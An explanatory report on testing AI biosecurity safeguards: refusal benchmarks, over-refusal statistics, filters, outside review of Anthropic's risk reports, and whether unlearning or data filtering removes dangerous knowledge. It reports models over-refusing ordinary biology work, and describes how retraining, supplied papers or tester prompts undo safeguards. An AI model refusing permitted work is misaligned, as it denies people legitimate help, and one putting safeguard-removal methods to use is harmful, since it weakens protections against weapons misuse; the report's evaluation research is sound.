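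*Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, an outside assessment posted on LessWrong, agrees that the model probably falls short of the second threshold but finds the evidence thin, partly because fewer than ten experts may have taken part. It also questions a test in which models and people designed RNA sequences, and estimates that the people had two to ten times the model's resources. In a separate trial, Anthropic gave the model more time, twice as many tokens (the units of text a model processes) and reports from earlier attempts, and its results improved on every measure. This fits the criticism, although the earlier reports may explain the improvement better than the extra time and tokens do.

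### Can a trusted reviewer replace published detail?

The review's most serious complaint is that Anthropic disclosed no independent assessment of the chemical and biological risk. Outside experts took part in the testing, and partner organizations ran or graded some exercises, but the card contains no outside assessment of the evidence as a whole. The review recommends that, at a minimum, an assessor see all the non-public data, question the company and publish a conclusion.

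Supporters of this approach can point out that a trusted reviewer often sees far more than a company could publish. When METR reviewed part of an Anthropic risk report from February 2026, it read five passages that Anthropic had redacted from the public version, saw a draft of an internal review, and received answers to more than two dozen questions. In the resulting *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, METR tries to indicate where its conclusions draw on non-public evidence. A reviewer can do the same with biology questions too hazardous to publish, and McCaslin and colleagues accept such statements for individual details.

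Publishing allows many readers to find problems that one reviewer can miss. Reed and colleagues note that several companies already share many details with government institutes, but they argue that the science is young, that testing is sometimes rushed, and that a wider group of experts could improve the methods. WMDP supports their argument, because outsiders who could read its questions found the longest-answer flaw that its expert checkers had missed. A confidential reviewer may also hesitate to publish a harsh verdict if the company could exclude that reviewer next time.

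Published detail also lets people compare models. Epoch AI argues that, of the biology evaluations in use, only benchmarks have reported results that outsiders can clearly interpret, because companies say too little about the others. If a reviewer said only that an expert exercise was sound, readers would not know whether the next model did better. Simula's *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5* compared that card with four earlier ones from Anthropic and with cards from OpenAI and Google. This comparison would not have been possible if the results had appeared only in a confidential summary.

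A reviewer's summary can reasonably replace hazardous questions and methods of getting around safeguards, but not the number of questions, the human scores or the model version, which a company can publish at almost no risk. Most of the gaps in Anthropic's card are low-risk details like these. The US government's classified cyber benchmark is an extreme case, with neither published criteria nor an outside assessor.

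None of the three reports from 2025 stated what result would have changed the decision. A reviewer can help with this too. STREAM allows a company to register its criteria privately with a credible outsider before testing begins. The outsider can then confirm publicly whether the company kept to them, even if some are too sensitive to publish.

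## Testing whether a model refuses

Anthropic's Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 have the same knowledge but differ in which questions they answer, because their safeguards differ. In a refusal test, the evaluator measures this difference by asking each model questions it should decline and counting how many it answers.

A refusal rate is weak evidence of what a model knows, because a model can refuse a question it could not have answered, or answer and be wrong. Suppose one model answers 90% of dangerous questions but gets only a tenth of those answers right, while another answers 10% and gets nine-tenths right. Both answer 9% of the questions correctly, but the second looks far safer on a refusal test. A model may also recognise a question as dangerous and still answer it, as models often did with DualChem questions they had flagged as dual-use.

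A model that refused everything would get a perfect score on dangerous questions, so evaluators also have to ask harmless questions and count how many the model answers. Answering a dangerous question is called under-refusal, and declining a harmless one is called over-refusal. A single safety score can hide over-refusal. *Alignment Drift in Multimodal LLMs* (2026) rated the harmfulness of models' responses and put refusals in the lowest category of harm. Claude models got low harm scores partly because they often refused.

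### How BioTIER works

SecureBio's *Measuring Biosecurity Safeguard Effectiveness with BioTIER* (July 2026) announced a test of both errors. The accompanying paper, *BioTIER* by Marshall, Medeiros and colleagues (2026), gives the details. Fifteen specialists with doctorates wrote the 542 prompts by hand, and each prompt needed unanimous approval after three rounds of review. The prompts fall into three sets.

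| Set | Prompts | Who should get an answer |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe Avoidance | 249 | Nobody, except specially vetted researchers who check whether safeguards work |
| Biomedical dual-use research of concern | 149 | Verified scientists, but not the general public |
| Related Biology | 144 | Everyone |

Sixty of the 144 harmless prompts concern risky subjects but ask only for general or widely known information. The other 84 are about ordinary biology. The writers varied the length, tone and framing of the prompts so that a model could not do well just by reacting to alarming words.

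The researchers tested 52 models from 10 developers between April and June 2026, and ran each prompt ten times. If the developer's service reported that it had blocked a response, they counted a refusal. Otherwise, three small AI models voted on whether the response contained what the user had asked for. All three agreed on about 96% of the responses they graded. A useful answer with a warning still counted as an answer, whether or not it was correct. An empty response usually counted as a refusal, so a technical fault could raise a model's score.

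SecureBio restricts access to the prompts, but the paper includes a few examples and the list of topics. AI developers and verified biosecurity researchers can apply for the full set. SecureBio also consults the list of topics from the dangerous prompts when it redacts its other reports.

SecureBio also held back some prompts, in case a developer with access to the others trains a model to refuse only those. Several AI companies helped pay for BioTIER, but Marshall and colleagues state that the funders had no role in the prompts, the analysis or the paper.

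### What the scores show

The models refused between 5.6% and 96.4% of the 398 dangerous prompts. Claude Sonnet 4.6 refused the most, and seven other Claude models refused more than 90%. Anthropic's smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 refused only 41.1%, which suggests that the company concentrates its safeguards on its most capable models. No open-weight model refused half of the dangerous prompts, and OpenAI's GPT-oss 120B came closest at 47.1%.

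Most models answered at least 98% of the harmless prompts. The main exceptions were the Claude models that refused the most dangerous prompts. Claude Sonnet 4.6 answered 76.3% of the harmless prompts, and Claude Opus 4.7 answered 78.7%.

A model with a refusal rate close to 100% can still answer several dangerous prompts. If it refuses 99% of the 398 dangerous prompts, it answers about four. Sonnet 4.6 answered 14. The researchers counted a prompt as answered if the model refused it in six or fewer of ten runs. Even a model that refused all 398 might answer some similar prompts. A rule of thumb for tests with no errors puts the highest plausible rate of answering such prompts at 3/398, or about one in 130.

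The headline score also combines two sets of prompts that need different treatment. A model that refused all 249 of the most dangerous prompts and answered the other 149 would score 62.6%. A model that refused all 149 of the less dangerous prompts but only 100 of the most dangerous would get the same score. The first model would suit a service for verified scientists, but the second would be unsafe for anyone. An evaluator should report the two sets separately, especially for a service with vetted users.

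Six of Sonnet 4.6's 14 answers to dangerous prompts were on one topic, and most of the 52 models answered every prompt on that topic. Marshall and colleagues report this weakness without naming the topic, so readers learn that the average hides a serious gap without being directed to it.

SecureBio attributes over-refusal mostly to misjudgements about harmless questions on risky subjects. The paper's counts broadly support this, since 23 of the 33 harmless prompts that Sonnet 4.6 refused were on such subjects. But the other ten were among the 84 prompts about ordinary biology, so the model refused about one in eight of those, often enough for a student or scientist to notice.

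Strict safeguards on one model also do less good when other models are permissive. The lowest-scoring model answered 379 of the 398 dangerous prompts, and only ten were consistently refused by all 52 models. The protection that strict models provide therefore depends on how much better their answers would have been than the permissive models' answers. This matters most for open-weight models.

BioTIER uses single questions in English and does not include deliberate attempts to defeat safeguards. The Government Accountability Office's *Artificial Intelligence*, released in November 2026, reports that safeguards on ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok failed to stop its testers from obtaining information that could help someone carry out an attack.

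### How much depends on the questions

*RefusalBench* (Weidener, Brkić and colleagues, 2026) is narrower, with 47 groups of three prompts, all about computational work on proteins. The prompts in each group set the same task but involve different proteins: a harmless human one, one from a more dangerous organism, and one linked to a tightly controlled pathogen or a toxin. If a model refuses the third prompt but not the first, the protein is the likely reason.

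The researchers subtracted each model's refusal rate on harmless prompts from its rate on the most sensitive ones, which they call dual-use. The result, known as Youden's J, is 0 for a model that refuses everything and 1 for a model that refuses every dual-use prompt and no harmless ones. xAI's Grok 4.20 scored highest of the 19 models, at 0.787, although six others refused more prompts overall. It refused 81.7% of dual-use prompts and 3.0% of harmless ones. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0.667 and its successor, Opus 4.7, scored 0.234. Both refused every dual-use prompt, but Opus 4.6 refused 33.3% of the harmless ones and Opus 4.7 refused 76.6%.

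Youden's J counts every refusal of a dual-use prompt as correct, which is debatable because these prompts describe legitimate research. The researchers also wrote 15 prompts with no legitimate purpose. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro refused 96% of those but only 17% of the dual-use prompts, so how careful the model appears depends on which set an evaluator uses. It also gave partial answers to 64% of the dual-use prompts, which a simple count of refusals would not show.

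The table shows how much a model's refusal rate depends on the choice of test. It gives the share of prompts that each model refused in the first BioTIER runs and in RefusalBench.

| Model | BioTIER, dangerous | BioTIER, harmless | RefusalBench, dual-use | RefusalBench, harmless |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 95.5% | 21.3% | 100% | 76.6% |
| Grok 4.20 | 80.2% | 2–5% | 81.7% | 3.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 67.2% | About 2% or less | 87.7% | 57.9% |
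| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 45.5% | About 2% or less | 17.0% | 3.8% |
| Kimi K2.6 | Under 30% | About 2% or less | 95.3% | 91.5% |

The results for Grok agree closely, but those for Kimi K2.6, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, are almost opposite. Weidener and colleagues describe Kimi as refusing nearly everything, while in BioTIER it refused few dangerous prompts and almost no harmless ones. The subject matter may explain part of the difference, since RefusalBench covers only protein work. The tests also used different instructions and scoring, ran on different dates, and may have reached Kimi through different services. Neither result safely supports a general claim about Kimi until someone runs both sets of prompts through the same service on the same day.

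The instructions a model receives before the question can greatly affect how often it refuses. When Weidener and colleagues changed only these instructions on a sample of 36 prompts, refusal rates varied by less than 7 percentage points for two Claude models, but by 27 to 87 points for three models from other companies. Evaluators should therefore report the exact instructions or, if they are sensitive, at least say whether they differ from what ordinary users get.

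The two benchmarks also differ in secrecy. The 141 RefusalBench prompts are public, so anyone can repeat the main test. The researchers withheld the 15 prompts with no legitimate purpose but published a hash of each, which lets an approved researcher confirm that a copy is genuine.

### Who is refusing, the model or a filter?

A refusal can come from the model, which has learned in training to decline certain requests, or from a filter, a separate program that screens the user's question, the model's answer, or both. The two kinds of refusal may look the same to the user, but a developer can tighten or loosen a filter without changing the model. Someone who downloads the model's weights does not get the filter with them.

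In *BioSecBench-Refusal*, Wintermute, Bhasin and colleagues (2026) counted tasks blocked by a filter separately from tasks the model itself declined. They gave AI agents 61 legitimate tasks adapted from published research and 46 fictional tasks with a biosecurity hazard that takes some analysis to recognise. They tested 16 combinations of a model and the software that runs it as an agent. For GPT-5.5, the filter blocked 40% of the legitimate tasks and the model itself declined 4%.

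Nearly all the combinations refused legitimate tasks more often than hazardous ones. Combinations that refused many tasks of one kind also refused many of the other, which suggests to the researchers that the filters respond more to a request's wording than to its biology. The researchers chose hard cases of both kinds, so everyday requests would probably produce fewer mistakes. Only two example tasks are public, so outsiders cannot easily judge how hard the rest are.

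When a filter blocks a question, the evaluator can't see how the model would have responded. Wintermute and colleagues had this problem when they asked models to judge whether each task was acceptable instead of doing it. GPT-5.5 and Grok flagged slightly more of the hazardous tasks this way, but the filters had blocked so many requests that the researchers had few of the models' own decisions to examine. An evaluator who wants to know whether the model itself would refuse needs access without the filter.

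### Scores that change within weeks

On 2 July 2026, Marshall and colleagues repeated BioTIER on four leading closed-weight models with the same prompts and marking, and found that three had changed substantially.

| Model | First run | Dangerous prompts refused at first | Refused on 2 July | Approximate change in prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 11 May | 45.5% | 73.5% | 111 more |
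| GPT-5.5 | 11 May | 67.2% | 52.3% | 59 fewer |
| Grok 4.20 | 12 May | 80.2% | 68.0% | 49 fewer |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 28 May | 94.9% | 95.0% | None |

SecureBio's announcement says Gemini's figure rose almost 30% during the three months in which SecureBio finished the test and wrote the paper. The rise was 28 percentage points, or about 62% in relative terms, and the two runs were seven weeks apart. The announcement also lists GPT-5.5 Pro among the models whose figures fell, but the paper's list of test dates shows that the researchers retested GPT-5.5.

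Chance probably doesn't explain changes this large. The researchers used the same 398 prompts in both runs, and even if they had used a fresh sample of that size for the second, chance would rarely have moved a score by more than about seven points.

Gemini's results apparently changed because Google added a filter to the service. None of the model's refusals came from a filter in May, but almost all did in July. The paper does not establish why GPT-5.5 and Grok began to answer more dangerous prompts. Their developers may have loosened the safeguards to reduce over-refusal. BioTIER could hardly have detected such a reduction in GPT-5.5, which already answered nearly all of the benchmark's harmless prompts. RefusalBench might have detected one, since GPT-5.5 refused more than half of that benchmark's harmless prompts in May.

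Each of the four models answered the same share of BioTIER's harmless prompts in both runs, to within about two percentage points. Gemini's new filter therefore stopped many more dangerous answers with little apparent effect on legitimate users, at least on these 144 questions.

A refusal score describes a service on a particular date, and the developer can change the service's safeguards without releasing a new model. A score from May may therefore be out of date when someone uses it to approve the service in July. The report should give the date, the service used and the share of refusals that came from a filter, and the evaluator should repeat the test on a schedule that the developer does not know in advance.

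A repeat test that finds no change also needs a margin of error. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026), which covers behaviour changes more generally, recommends stating how large a change the test could have missed. It also warns that an overall score can hide a change confined to one area. Opus 4.8's steady 95% is good evidence against a large overall shift, but a developer could loosen safeguards on one small topic and barely change the overall score. Evaluators can look for such changes by comparing the two runs topic by topic, as Marshall and colleagues did, and by writing extra prompts for the topics where a mistake would matter most.

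## Testing whether the knowledge is gone

A developer can quickly change what a service answers by loosening its filter, because the underlying model already has the knowledge. Unlearning and pretraining data filtering are meant to leave the model without that knowledge. An evaluator can't confirm that they have worked just by asking questions, because a model that never learned a fact can give the same wrong answer as one that still has it in its weights.

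Whether dangerous knowledge is gone or only hidden matters because hidden knowledge may return after a little further training. If the knowledge is gone, an attacker has to find good material and train the model on it.

Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, give a precise definition of removal. They use the example of the World Health Organization, founded in 1948. Unlearning has removed that fact if, apart from random variation, the weights would have come out the same had the true year been 1949. Let Y be the answer, θ the weights after ordinary training and U(θ) the weights after unlearning. Removal then means

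I(U(θ); Y) = 0

where I is mutual information, a measure of how much one quantity reveals about another. Researchers can't calculate this directly for a large model, so they try to bring the missing knowledge back and measure how much returns.

### The unlearning method released with WMDP

Li and colleagues released the WMDP benchmark with an unlearning method called representation misdirection for unlearning (RMU). Each layer of a language model turns text into a set of numbers, called activations, which the next layer uses. RMU trains the model further so that dangerous text produces scrambled activations in some layers, while harmless text produces much the same activations as before. Li and colleagues applied RMU to the small model they used to compare WMDP's public and private questions.

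Scrambled activations explain why the model answers badly, but they are little evidence that the facts are gone from the weights. Deeb and Roger cite earlier work in which people extracted the hidden information from an RMU model just by talking to it, although the model had resisted many automated attempts.

One other unlearning method trains the model to assign a lower probability to the unwanted text, and another trains it on wrong answers. Developers have usually judged all these methods by how far the model's test score falls, but the score can fall whether the knowledge has been removed or only hidden.

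### Retraining on some facts and testing on others

If an evaluator retrains the unlearned model on the dangerous subject and its score rises, the evaluator can't tell whether the model has recovered old knowledge or learned it afresh from the new material.

Deeb and Roger avoided this problem by using facts that nobody could infer from one another, such as the years of major events in the twentieth century. They applied unlearning to all the facts, retrained the model on most of them, and tested it only on the rest. If the model then gets the remaining dates right, they must have still been in its weights, and the retraining only reversed a general tendency not to output that kind of fact.

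The researchers checked this reasoning with invented people and randomly chosen birth years. They took a model that had never seen any of these birthdays, retrained it on some, and asked it about the others. It scored at most 31.2%, not far above the 25% expected from guessing, so the retraining taught it almost nothing about the remaining birthdays.

They also built a model that they knew was hiding knowledge. They taught it the birthdays by training half of its layers, then trained only the other half to conceal them, which left the facts in place. Its score on the concealed birthdays fell to 35%, and retraining on some of them brought the score on the others back to 83%. A test for hidden knowledge is much more convincing when its designers have shown that it detects knowledge they know is present and finds none when the knowledge is absent.

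### How much came back

Deeb and Roger tried three unlearning methods, including RMU, mainly on Llama 3 8B, an open-weight model from Meta. They measured the result as a recovery rate:

recovery rate = accuracy of the unlearned model after retraining / accuracy of the original model after the same retraining

For facts the model had learned in its original training, the recovery rate was at least 88% with every method, as long as the unlearning had not badly damaged the model's other knowledge. Some of these facts were tested with questions from WMDP, after the researchers had removed overlapping ones.

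This rate is not corrected for guessing, so it somewhat overstates recovery. Suppose the original model scored 60% on a test with four options. A model with no knowledge would score 25% by guessing, which is a recovery rate of 42%. A recovery rate of 88% would put the unlearned model at 52.8%, which is 27.8 of the original 35 points above chance, or 79%. Even after this correction, most of the supposedly removed knowledge had survived.

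The methods also failed when the researchers applied them more strongly. In one experiment, Deeb and Roger made the unlearning so strong that the model's accuracy on other subjects fell to 25%, which would make it useless as a product. Its accuracy on the removed facts was still high after retraining.

The invented birthdays, which Deeb and Roger had taught the model shortly before unlearning them, were an exception, with recovery rates below 35% for two of the three methods. They suspect that recently added facts produce shallow changes that are easier to reverse. A developer who demonstrates an unlearning method on facts it has just taught the model may therefore overstate how well the method works on knowledge from the original training.

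A model that passes this test may still have hidden knowledge. If an unlearning method concealed each fact in a different part of the model, recovering some facts would not expose the rest. The test also needs facts that are independent of one another, so it doesn't suit a skill such as programming. Small amounts of surviving knowledge could also go unnoticed, because with 157 questions in each of two runs, each accuracy figure is uncertain by up to about 5.5 percentage points either way.

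### Unlearning in 2026

Retraining can still undo newer methods of suppressing knowledge. *Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety* (Rosati, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) reports results for nine such methods, several designed specifically to resist retraining, all applied to the same open-weight model. The suppressed models initially scored between 20% and 34% on WMDP's biology questions, close to chance. After brief further training, every one could score above 60%.

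That experiment doesn't separate recovery from fresh learning as cleanly as Deeb and Roger's, but researchers can also compare an unlearned model with one that never saw the material. If the unlearned model learns the material much faster, it probably still had some of the knowledge. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (Rathi and Radford, 2026) made this comparison using medical knowledge. To catch up with an ordinary model, the largest model unlearned with RMU needed about a thirteenth as much medical text as a model trained with the strictest filter. A model trained with a cruder filter, which removed whole documents, needed only 1.5 times as much text as the RMU model, perhaps because that filter had let some medical text through.

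Before retraining, the RMU model was much worse at predicting medical text than the filtered models, but it then recovered the fastest. A very low score after unlearning is therefore poor evidence that the knowledge is gone. RMU's resistance to retraining also weakened faster than filtering's as the models grew.

MaxEnt, a newer unlearning method, did no better. Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026) found in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* that after further training, a model treated with MaxEnt recovered almost to the level of an ordinary model, while models never trained on the material remained well behind.

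There is also a theoretical reason to doubt defences that leave a model's answers unchanged but make further training very slow. Rosati and colleagues devised such a method and showed that it works when nobody is trying to defeat it. They then proved that an attacker who knows enough about a broad class of these methods, including their own, can restore normal training speed with only a linear increase in model size. Such a defence may still prevent accidents, but it would not stop a skilled and determined attacker.

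### Keeping dangerous text out of training

A model trained without the dangerous text should contain much less hidden knowledge. Few researchers outside the large AI companies can test this because it requires training a model from scratch. In *Deep Ignorance*, a 2025 paper that appeared at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2026, O'Brien and colleagues trained several models with 6.9 billion parameters. They used the same design and the same amount of text, 550 billion tokens, for each model, so they could attribute differences between the models to the filtering of the training text.

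The researchers used a language model to compile a blocklist of about 6,000 terms that seldom occur outside the biology they wanted to remove. Documents with fewer than two of these terms, about 92% of the total, went straight into the training data. The strong filter discarded the rest, which made up 8.4% of documents in the main stage of training and 9.4% in a final stage that used higher-quality text. The weak filter was the same in the main stage, but in the final stage it sent flagged documents to a small classifier, which kept those it classified as harmless, so only about 5% of documents in that stage were discarded. Filtering added less than 1% to the computing needed for training.

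Many of the discarded documents were harmless because the researchers chose to remove too much rather than risk missing something. They decided not to publish the removed text.

The filtered models did about as well as guessing on WMDP's biology questions when the researchers judged each answer separately, a format that avoids some multiple-choice shortcuts. The paper reports no loss of unrelated ability on four standard tests. O'Brien and colleagues are slightly more cautious in a blog post about the work, where they note that the strong filter led to small drops on MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge. They were surprised that removing around a tenth of the data had so little effect. The paper acknowledges that standard tests could still miss a loss in some narrow field.

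### How well filtering resisted retraining

The researchers then tried to teach the filtered models the missing biology. The models' scores improved but stayed well below the unfiltered model's, even after 10,000 further training steps (updates to the weights) on 300 million tokens of relevant text. Earlier safeguards had typically failed within several hundred steps.

One of those safeguards was circuit breaking, which scrambles a trained model's processing of dangerous subjects, much as RMU does. Its protection soon disappeared when O'Brien and colleagues trained the model further on text unrelated to biology. The model could not have learned any biology from that text, so the knowledge must have been in its weights already. The same training did not raise the filtered models' scores. A company that adapts a model to its own documents could therefore remove a safeguard like circuit breaking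 without meaning to.

Ten thousand steps is a lot compared with earlier experiments, but O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that it is still a small amount of training. The 300 million tokens amount to about 0.05% of the original training text, and anyone able to run a hundred steps could probably run several thousand more at little extra cost. The researchers therefore describe filtering as resistant to tampering rather than robust against it, and hope that attackers would struggle to obtain enough good text. It is unclear how hard that would be for truly dangerous subjects.

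Their results also depend on how they measured knowledge. When they directly altered the models' activations, the filtered models' scores rose on multiple-choice questions but not when the researchers judged each answer separately. The models may simply have become better at spotting likely answers. An evaluator who used only the multiple-choice version could have concluded that the filter had not removed the knowledge.

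The researchers also tried to strengthen the filter by adding false biology to the training data, but this often raised the filtered models' scores. They suspect that even incorrect text made the models familiar enough with the subject to exploit shortcuts in the test.

### Giving the model the missing facts

A model can use facts it never learned if someone puts them in the prompt. To measure this, O'Brien and colleagues made 1,000 questions from the abstracts of biology papers. The filtered models scored close to chance without the abstracts, but nearly as well as the unfiltered model when the prompt included the relevant abstract.

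Circuit breaking performed much better on this test because it disrupts the model's reasoning about the subject wherever the information comes from. Adding it to a filtered model therefore made up for a weakness in each method. But when the researchers both trained the models further and supplied them with information, every defence they tested failed.

The paper played down this weakness by arguing that if a model could find dangerous information with a search tool, a person could use the same tool, so the model would add little. In a later post on the forum LessWrong, O'Brien (2026), one of the study's two lead authors, called this a failure of foresight. O'Brien can program, but by autumn 2026 was still getting a great deal of help from AI agents that ran experiments around the clock. An agent can likewise help someone who already has the relevant papers by reading them, combining them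 and solving problems along the way.

O'Brien now worries that the study painted "a too rosy picture" of filtering and that companies treat it as a complete solution. O'Brien argues that the developer of an open-weight model would also have to stop the model from reasoning about dangerous information that a user supplies, and nobody yet knows how to do that in a way that survives tampering.

The same property could be useful in a closed-weight model. A developer could offer everyone a filtered model and give only vetted scientists access to a database containing the missing knowledge.

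An evaluator should test a filtered model both with and without reference material. A low score without the material suggests that the model lacks the facts, and a high score with it shows that the model can still use them when given them.

### Anthropic's one-third cut

In Anthropic's *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025) used a classifier to score documents for harmful information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. They removed those above a threshold and trained a new model on the rest. Accuracy on WMDP questions fell from 33.7% without the filter to 30.8% with it. They found no significant drop on tests of harmless abilities, including ordinary chemistry and biology.

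Anthropic describes this as a 33% reduction relative to chance. The unfiltered model was 8.7 points above the 25% expected from guessing, and the filtered model was 5.8 points above it:

(8.7 − 5.8) / 8.7 = 2.9 / 8.7 = 0.33

The filter removed a third of the measured knowledge. Each accuracy figure has a margin of error of 0.4 points, so if the two errors are independent, the true reduction is probably between about 28% and 39%.

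A one-third cut is only 2.9 percentage points here because the unfiltered model scored little better than chance. After correcting for guessing, its score of 33.7% becomes about 12%, and the filtered model's 30.8% becomes about 8%. The table shows what the same relative cut would do to stronger models. Only the first row comes from Anthropic's experiment.

| Accuracy without the filter | Accuracy after a one-third cut | Answers known per 100, before and after |
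|---|---|---|
| 33.7% | 30.8% | 12 and 8 |
| 50% | 41.7% | 33 and 22 |
| 85% | 65% | 80 and 53 |

In the last row, the filter removes 20 points but leaves a model that knows more than half the answers. "A 33% reduction" fits all three rows, so an evaluator needs both accuracy figures and the chance level to judge a claim like Anthropic's. The experiment doesn't show that a filter would remove the same share of knowledge from a stronger model.

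Developers who report only how accurately a classifier labels documents have not shown that their filter works. In the same experiment, Chen and colleagues tested their classifiers on artificial documents written by a language model. A large model following written instructions scored best, at 0.96 on a scale where 1 is perfect. But when they added it as a second check on documents that a smaller classifier had flagged, the resulting filter slightly increased the trained model's harmful knowledge. They suggest the reason is that real training documents differ from the artificial ones.

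Some of the artificial documents were answers to WMDP questions, and the researchers also used WMDP to compare filters and measure the final result. They chose one threshold from several they had tried. The one-third figure may therefore make the filter look slightly better than it is, and testing the chosen filter on new questions would show by how much. Chen and colleagues left measuring how much knowledge would return after further training for future work.

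### Filtering words instead of documents

Filtering whole documents can leave dangerous passages in otherwise harmless documents and discard useful science from documents about dangerous subjects. Rathi and Radford filtered individual tokens instead. One version of their method keeps the flagged tokens in the model's input but does not train the model to predict them. The other replaces them with a blank marker.

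One study used medicine as a harmless substitute for dangerous knowledge and tried to preserve closely related biology. Filtering tokens reduced medical knowledge as much as filtering documents did, and it did less damage to biology knowledge. The largest models had 1.8 billion parameters, and the filtered ones scored close to chance on two sets of medical exam questions.

In the study, the largest model trained with blanked-out tokens predicted medical text only as well as an ordinary model trained with one seven-thousandth of the computing power, a 7,000-fold slowdown. Document filtering produced a slowdown of about 30-fold. The 7,000-fold figure describes how little medicine the model learned during training. It does not mean that an attacker would need 7,000 times as much computing power to restore the knowledge.

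The slowdown grew with model size, which is encouraging. But in the retraining tests, larger models needed less medical text to catch up, as a share of their original training, even when Rathi and Radford had filtered the training data. They also warn that the trend toward larger slowdowns might reverse, because a sufficiently capable model could learn a dangerous skill from the few examples a filter misses. Small increases in labelling errors already made their filters noticeably less effective.

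Filtering might also make a model worse at recognising which questions to refuse, since it has seen less of the subject. Rathi and Radford trained their models to decline medical questions and answer ordinary ones. The model with blanked-out tokens refused medical questions about twice as often as the unfiltered model, without refusing noticeably more ordinary requests. But the model trained on filtered documents refused ordinary requests almost as often as medical ones. An evaluator who tested it only on medical questions would have missed this.

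### Confining knowledge to a removable part

Selective gradient masking tries to gather unwanted knowledge in a small part of the model, which the developer can then delete. During training, a model's errors produce gradients, which are used to adjust each of its parameters. In *Beyond Data Filtering*, Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025) set aside a small share of the parameters for the unwanted subject. When the model reads text labelled as being about that subject, only those parameters change. When it reads text known to be harmless, those parameters are switched off, so the rest of the model learns to work without them. After training, the developer sets them to zero.

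The method's main advantage is that it tolerates labelling mistakes. If a filter misses a dangerous document, the whole model learns from it. With gradient masking, the reserved parameters already handle the subject, so they tend to absorb most of what the model learns from unlabelled text too. Shilov and colleagues trained a model on children's stories in English and Spanish and tried to remove the Spanish. When they left a fifth of the Spanish text unlabelled, about 144 million tokens, the finished model had learned only as much Spanish as an ordinary model would from 965,000 tokens, so less than 1% of the information had leaked into the rest of the model.

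Researchers also used gradient masking to remove biology knowledge from a model trained on Wikipedia. The model needed about 92 million tokens of biology text to catch up with an ordinary model, the same as a model trained on strictly filtered data. A model treated with RMU needed only 13 million. Gradient masking reduced training efficiency by about 5% to 6%.

Roland and colleagues at AE Studio, in collaboration with Anthropic, extended the idea to let a developer switch several kinds of knowledge on or off, a method they call modular pretraining. The model has a separate module for each sensitive subject, and text on a subject mainly trains that subject's module. Deleting a module removes most of the model's knowledge of that subject. With four modules, one training run can produce 16 versions of the model, whereas a developer using filtering would need a separate run for each version.

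The experiments began with topics in children's stories, such as aliens, and then moved to virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and specialist computer code. Deleting a module worked nearly as well as never training on the subject, and the resulting model resisted further training about as well as one trained on filtered data. When half the training text had no labels, the modular model lost more of the unwanted knowledge than the model trained on filtered data.

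Modular pretraining could also help evaluators. A developer could supply two versions of a model from the same training run, one with the virology module and one without, and the evaluator could give both the same restricted questions. If the first answered well and the second scored at chance, the evaluator would know that the second failed because the module was deleted, not because the questions were too hard for the model. Anyone who downloaded the weights before the developer deleted the module would still have a model with the virology knowledge. Anthropic has not used the method in its production models.

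### What harmless stand-ins leave unproven

Researchers use stand-ins because they can publish everything about them and because small models know too little about weapons for a test to measure. Shilov and colleagues, for example, say their models were too small to give meaningful results on WMDP. The table compares what the five studies removed and how they measured the effect.

| Study | Knowledge removed | Largest model | Main measure |
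|---|---|---|---|
| O'Brien and colleagues | Biology related to weapons | 6.9 billion parameters | WMDP biology questions |
| Chen and colleagues | Information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons | "Medium", with no figure given | WMDP questions |
| Rathi and Radford | Medicine | 1.8 billion | Prediction of medical text, and medical exams |
| Shilov and colleagues | Spanish, then biology in Wikipedia | 254 million | Prediction of text |
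| Roland and colleagues | Story topics, then virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and specialist code | 5 billion | Prediction of text |

None of the five studies reports results on restricted questions. Two used WMDP, whose writers left out the most dangerous material, and the other three mostly measured how well a model predicts text. A model that predicts virology papers badly probably knows less virology, but this measure can't show whether the model has lost the specific facts that would help an attacker.

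Dangerous knowledge could be harder to remove than stand-ins such as Spanish and medicine. Spanish is easy to tell from English, so a classifier can label it almost perfectly, and medicine has a large vocabulary of its own. The facts that matter for a weapon may be scattered through ordinary papers on vaccines or pesticides. A filter broad enough to catch them could also remove useful science, and a narrower one would miss some. But dangerous knowledge is much rarer than medicine, so a model has fewer chances to learn it. Biology made up about 4% of the text in the Wikipedia experiment, and Shilov and colleagues think dangerous material probably makes up a smaller share in practice.

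O'Brien and colleagues have released their filtered and unfiltered models, so anyone with a private biology test can run it on both without revealing the questions. The comparison is informative only if the unfiltered model does clearly better than guessing. That model is weak and might score no better than chance on a harder restricted test, in which case a chance score from the filtered model would not show whether the filter had worked.

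The other large gap in the evidence concerns model size. Roland and colleagues found that removal worked better in larger models when each was compared with an ordinary model of the same size, but the larger models still knew more about the removed subjects than the smaller ones did. A user who wants help with a weapon benefits from whatever the model still knows, regardless of how it compares with an ordinary model. Readers of O'Brien's posts also objected that a strong enough model could work out missing facts from general chemistry and biology. Small models reason too poorly to test this.

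Kimi K3.1 Pro, an open-weight model from Moonshot AI, provides some evidence at a much larger scale. AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model as fears grow* (2026) puts it in the 3-trillion-parameter class, more than 400 times the size of the models in *Deep Ignorance*. To reduce its hacking ability, Moonshot removed cybersecurity material from the training text and from the practice tasks used later in training. According to InternetUA's *Щоб не озброїти хакерів* (2026), a Ukrainian report that cites Reuters, the model scored 81% on the company's internal test of finding and exploiting software flaws, against 90.5% for a version without these measures. The filtered model was still better at hacking than its predecessor.

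The measures roughly doubled the failure rate, from 9.5% to 19%, but the model still passed about four-fifths of the test. The unfiltered version scored close to the maximum, so harder tasks might have shown a larger difference. O'Brien considers the results "pretty weak" and worries that people will remember the headline about reduced hacking ability and overlook how small the reduction was.

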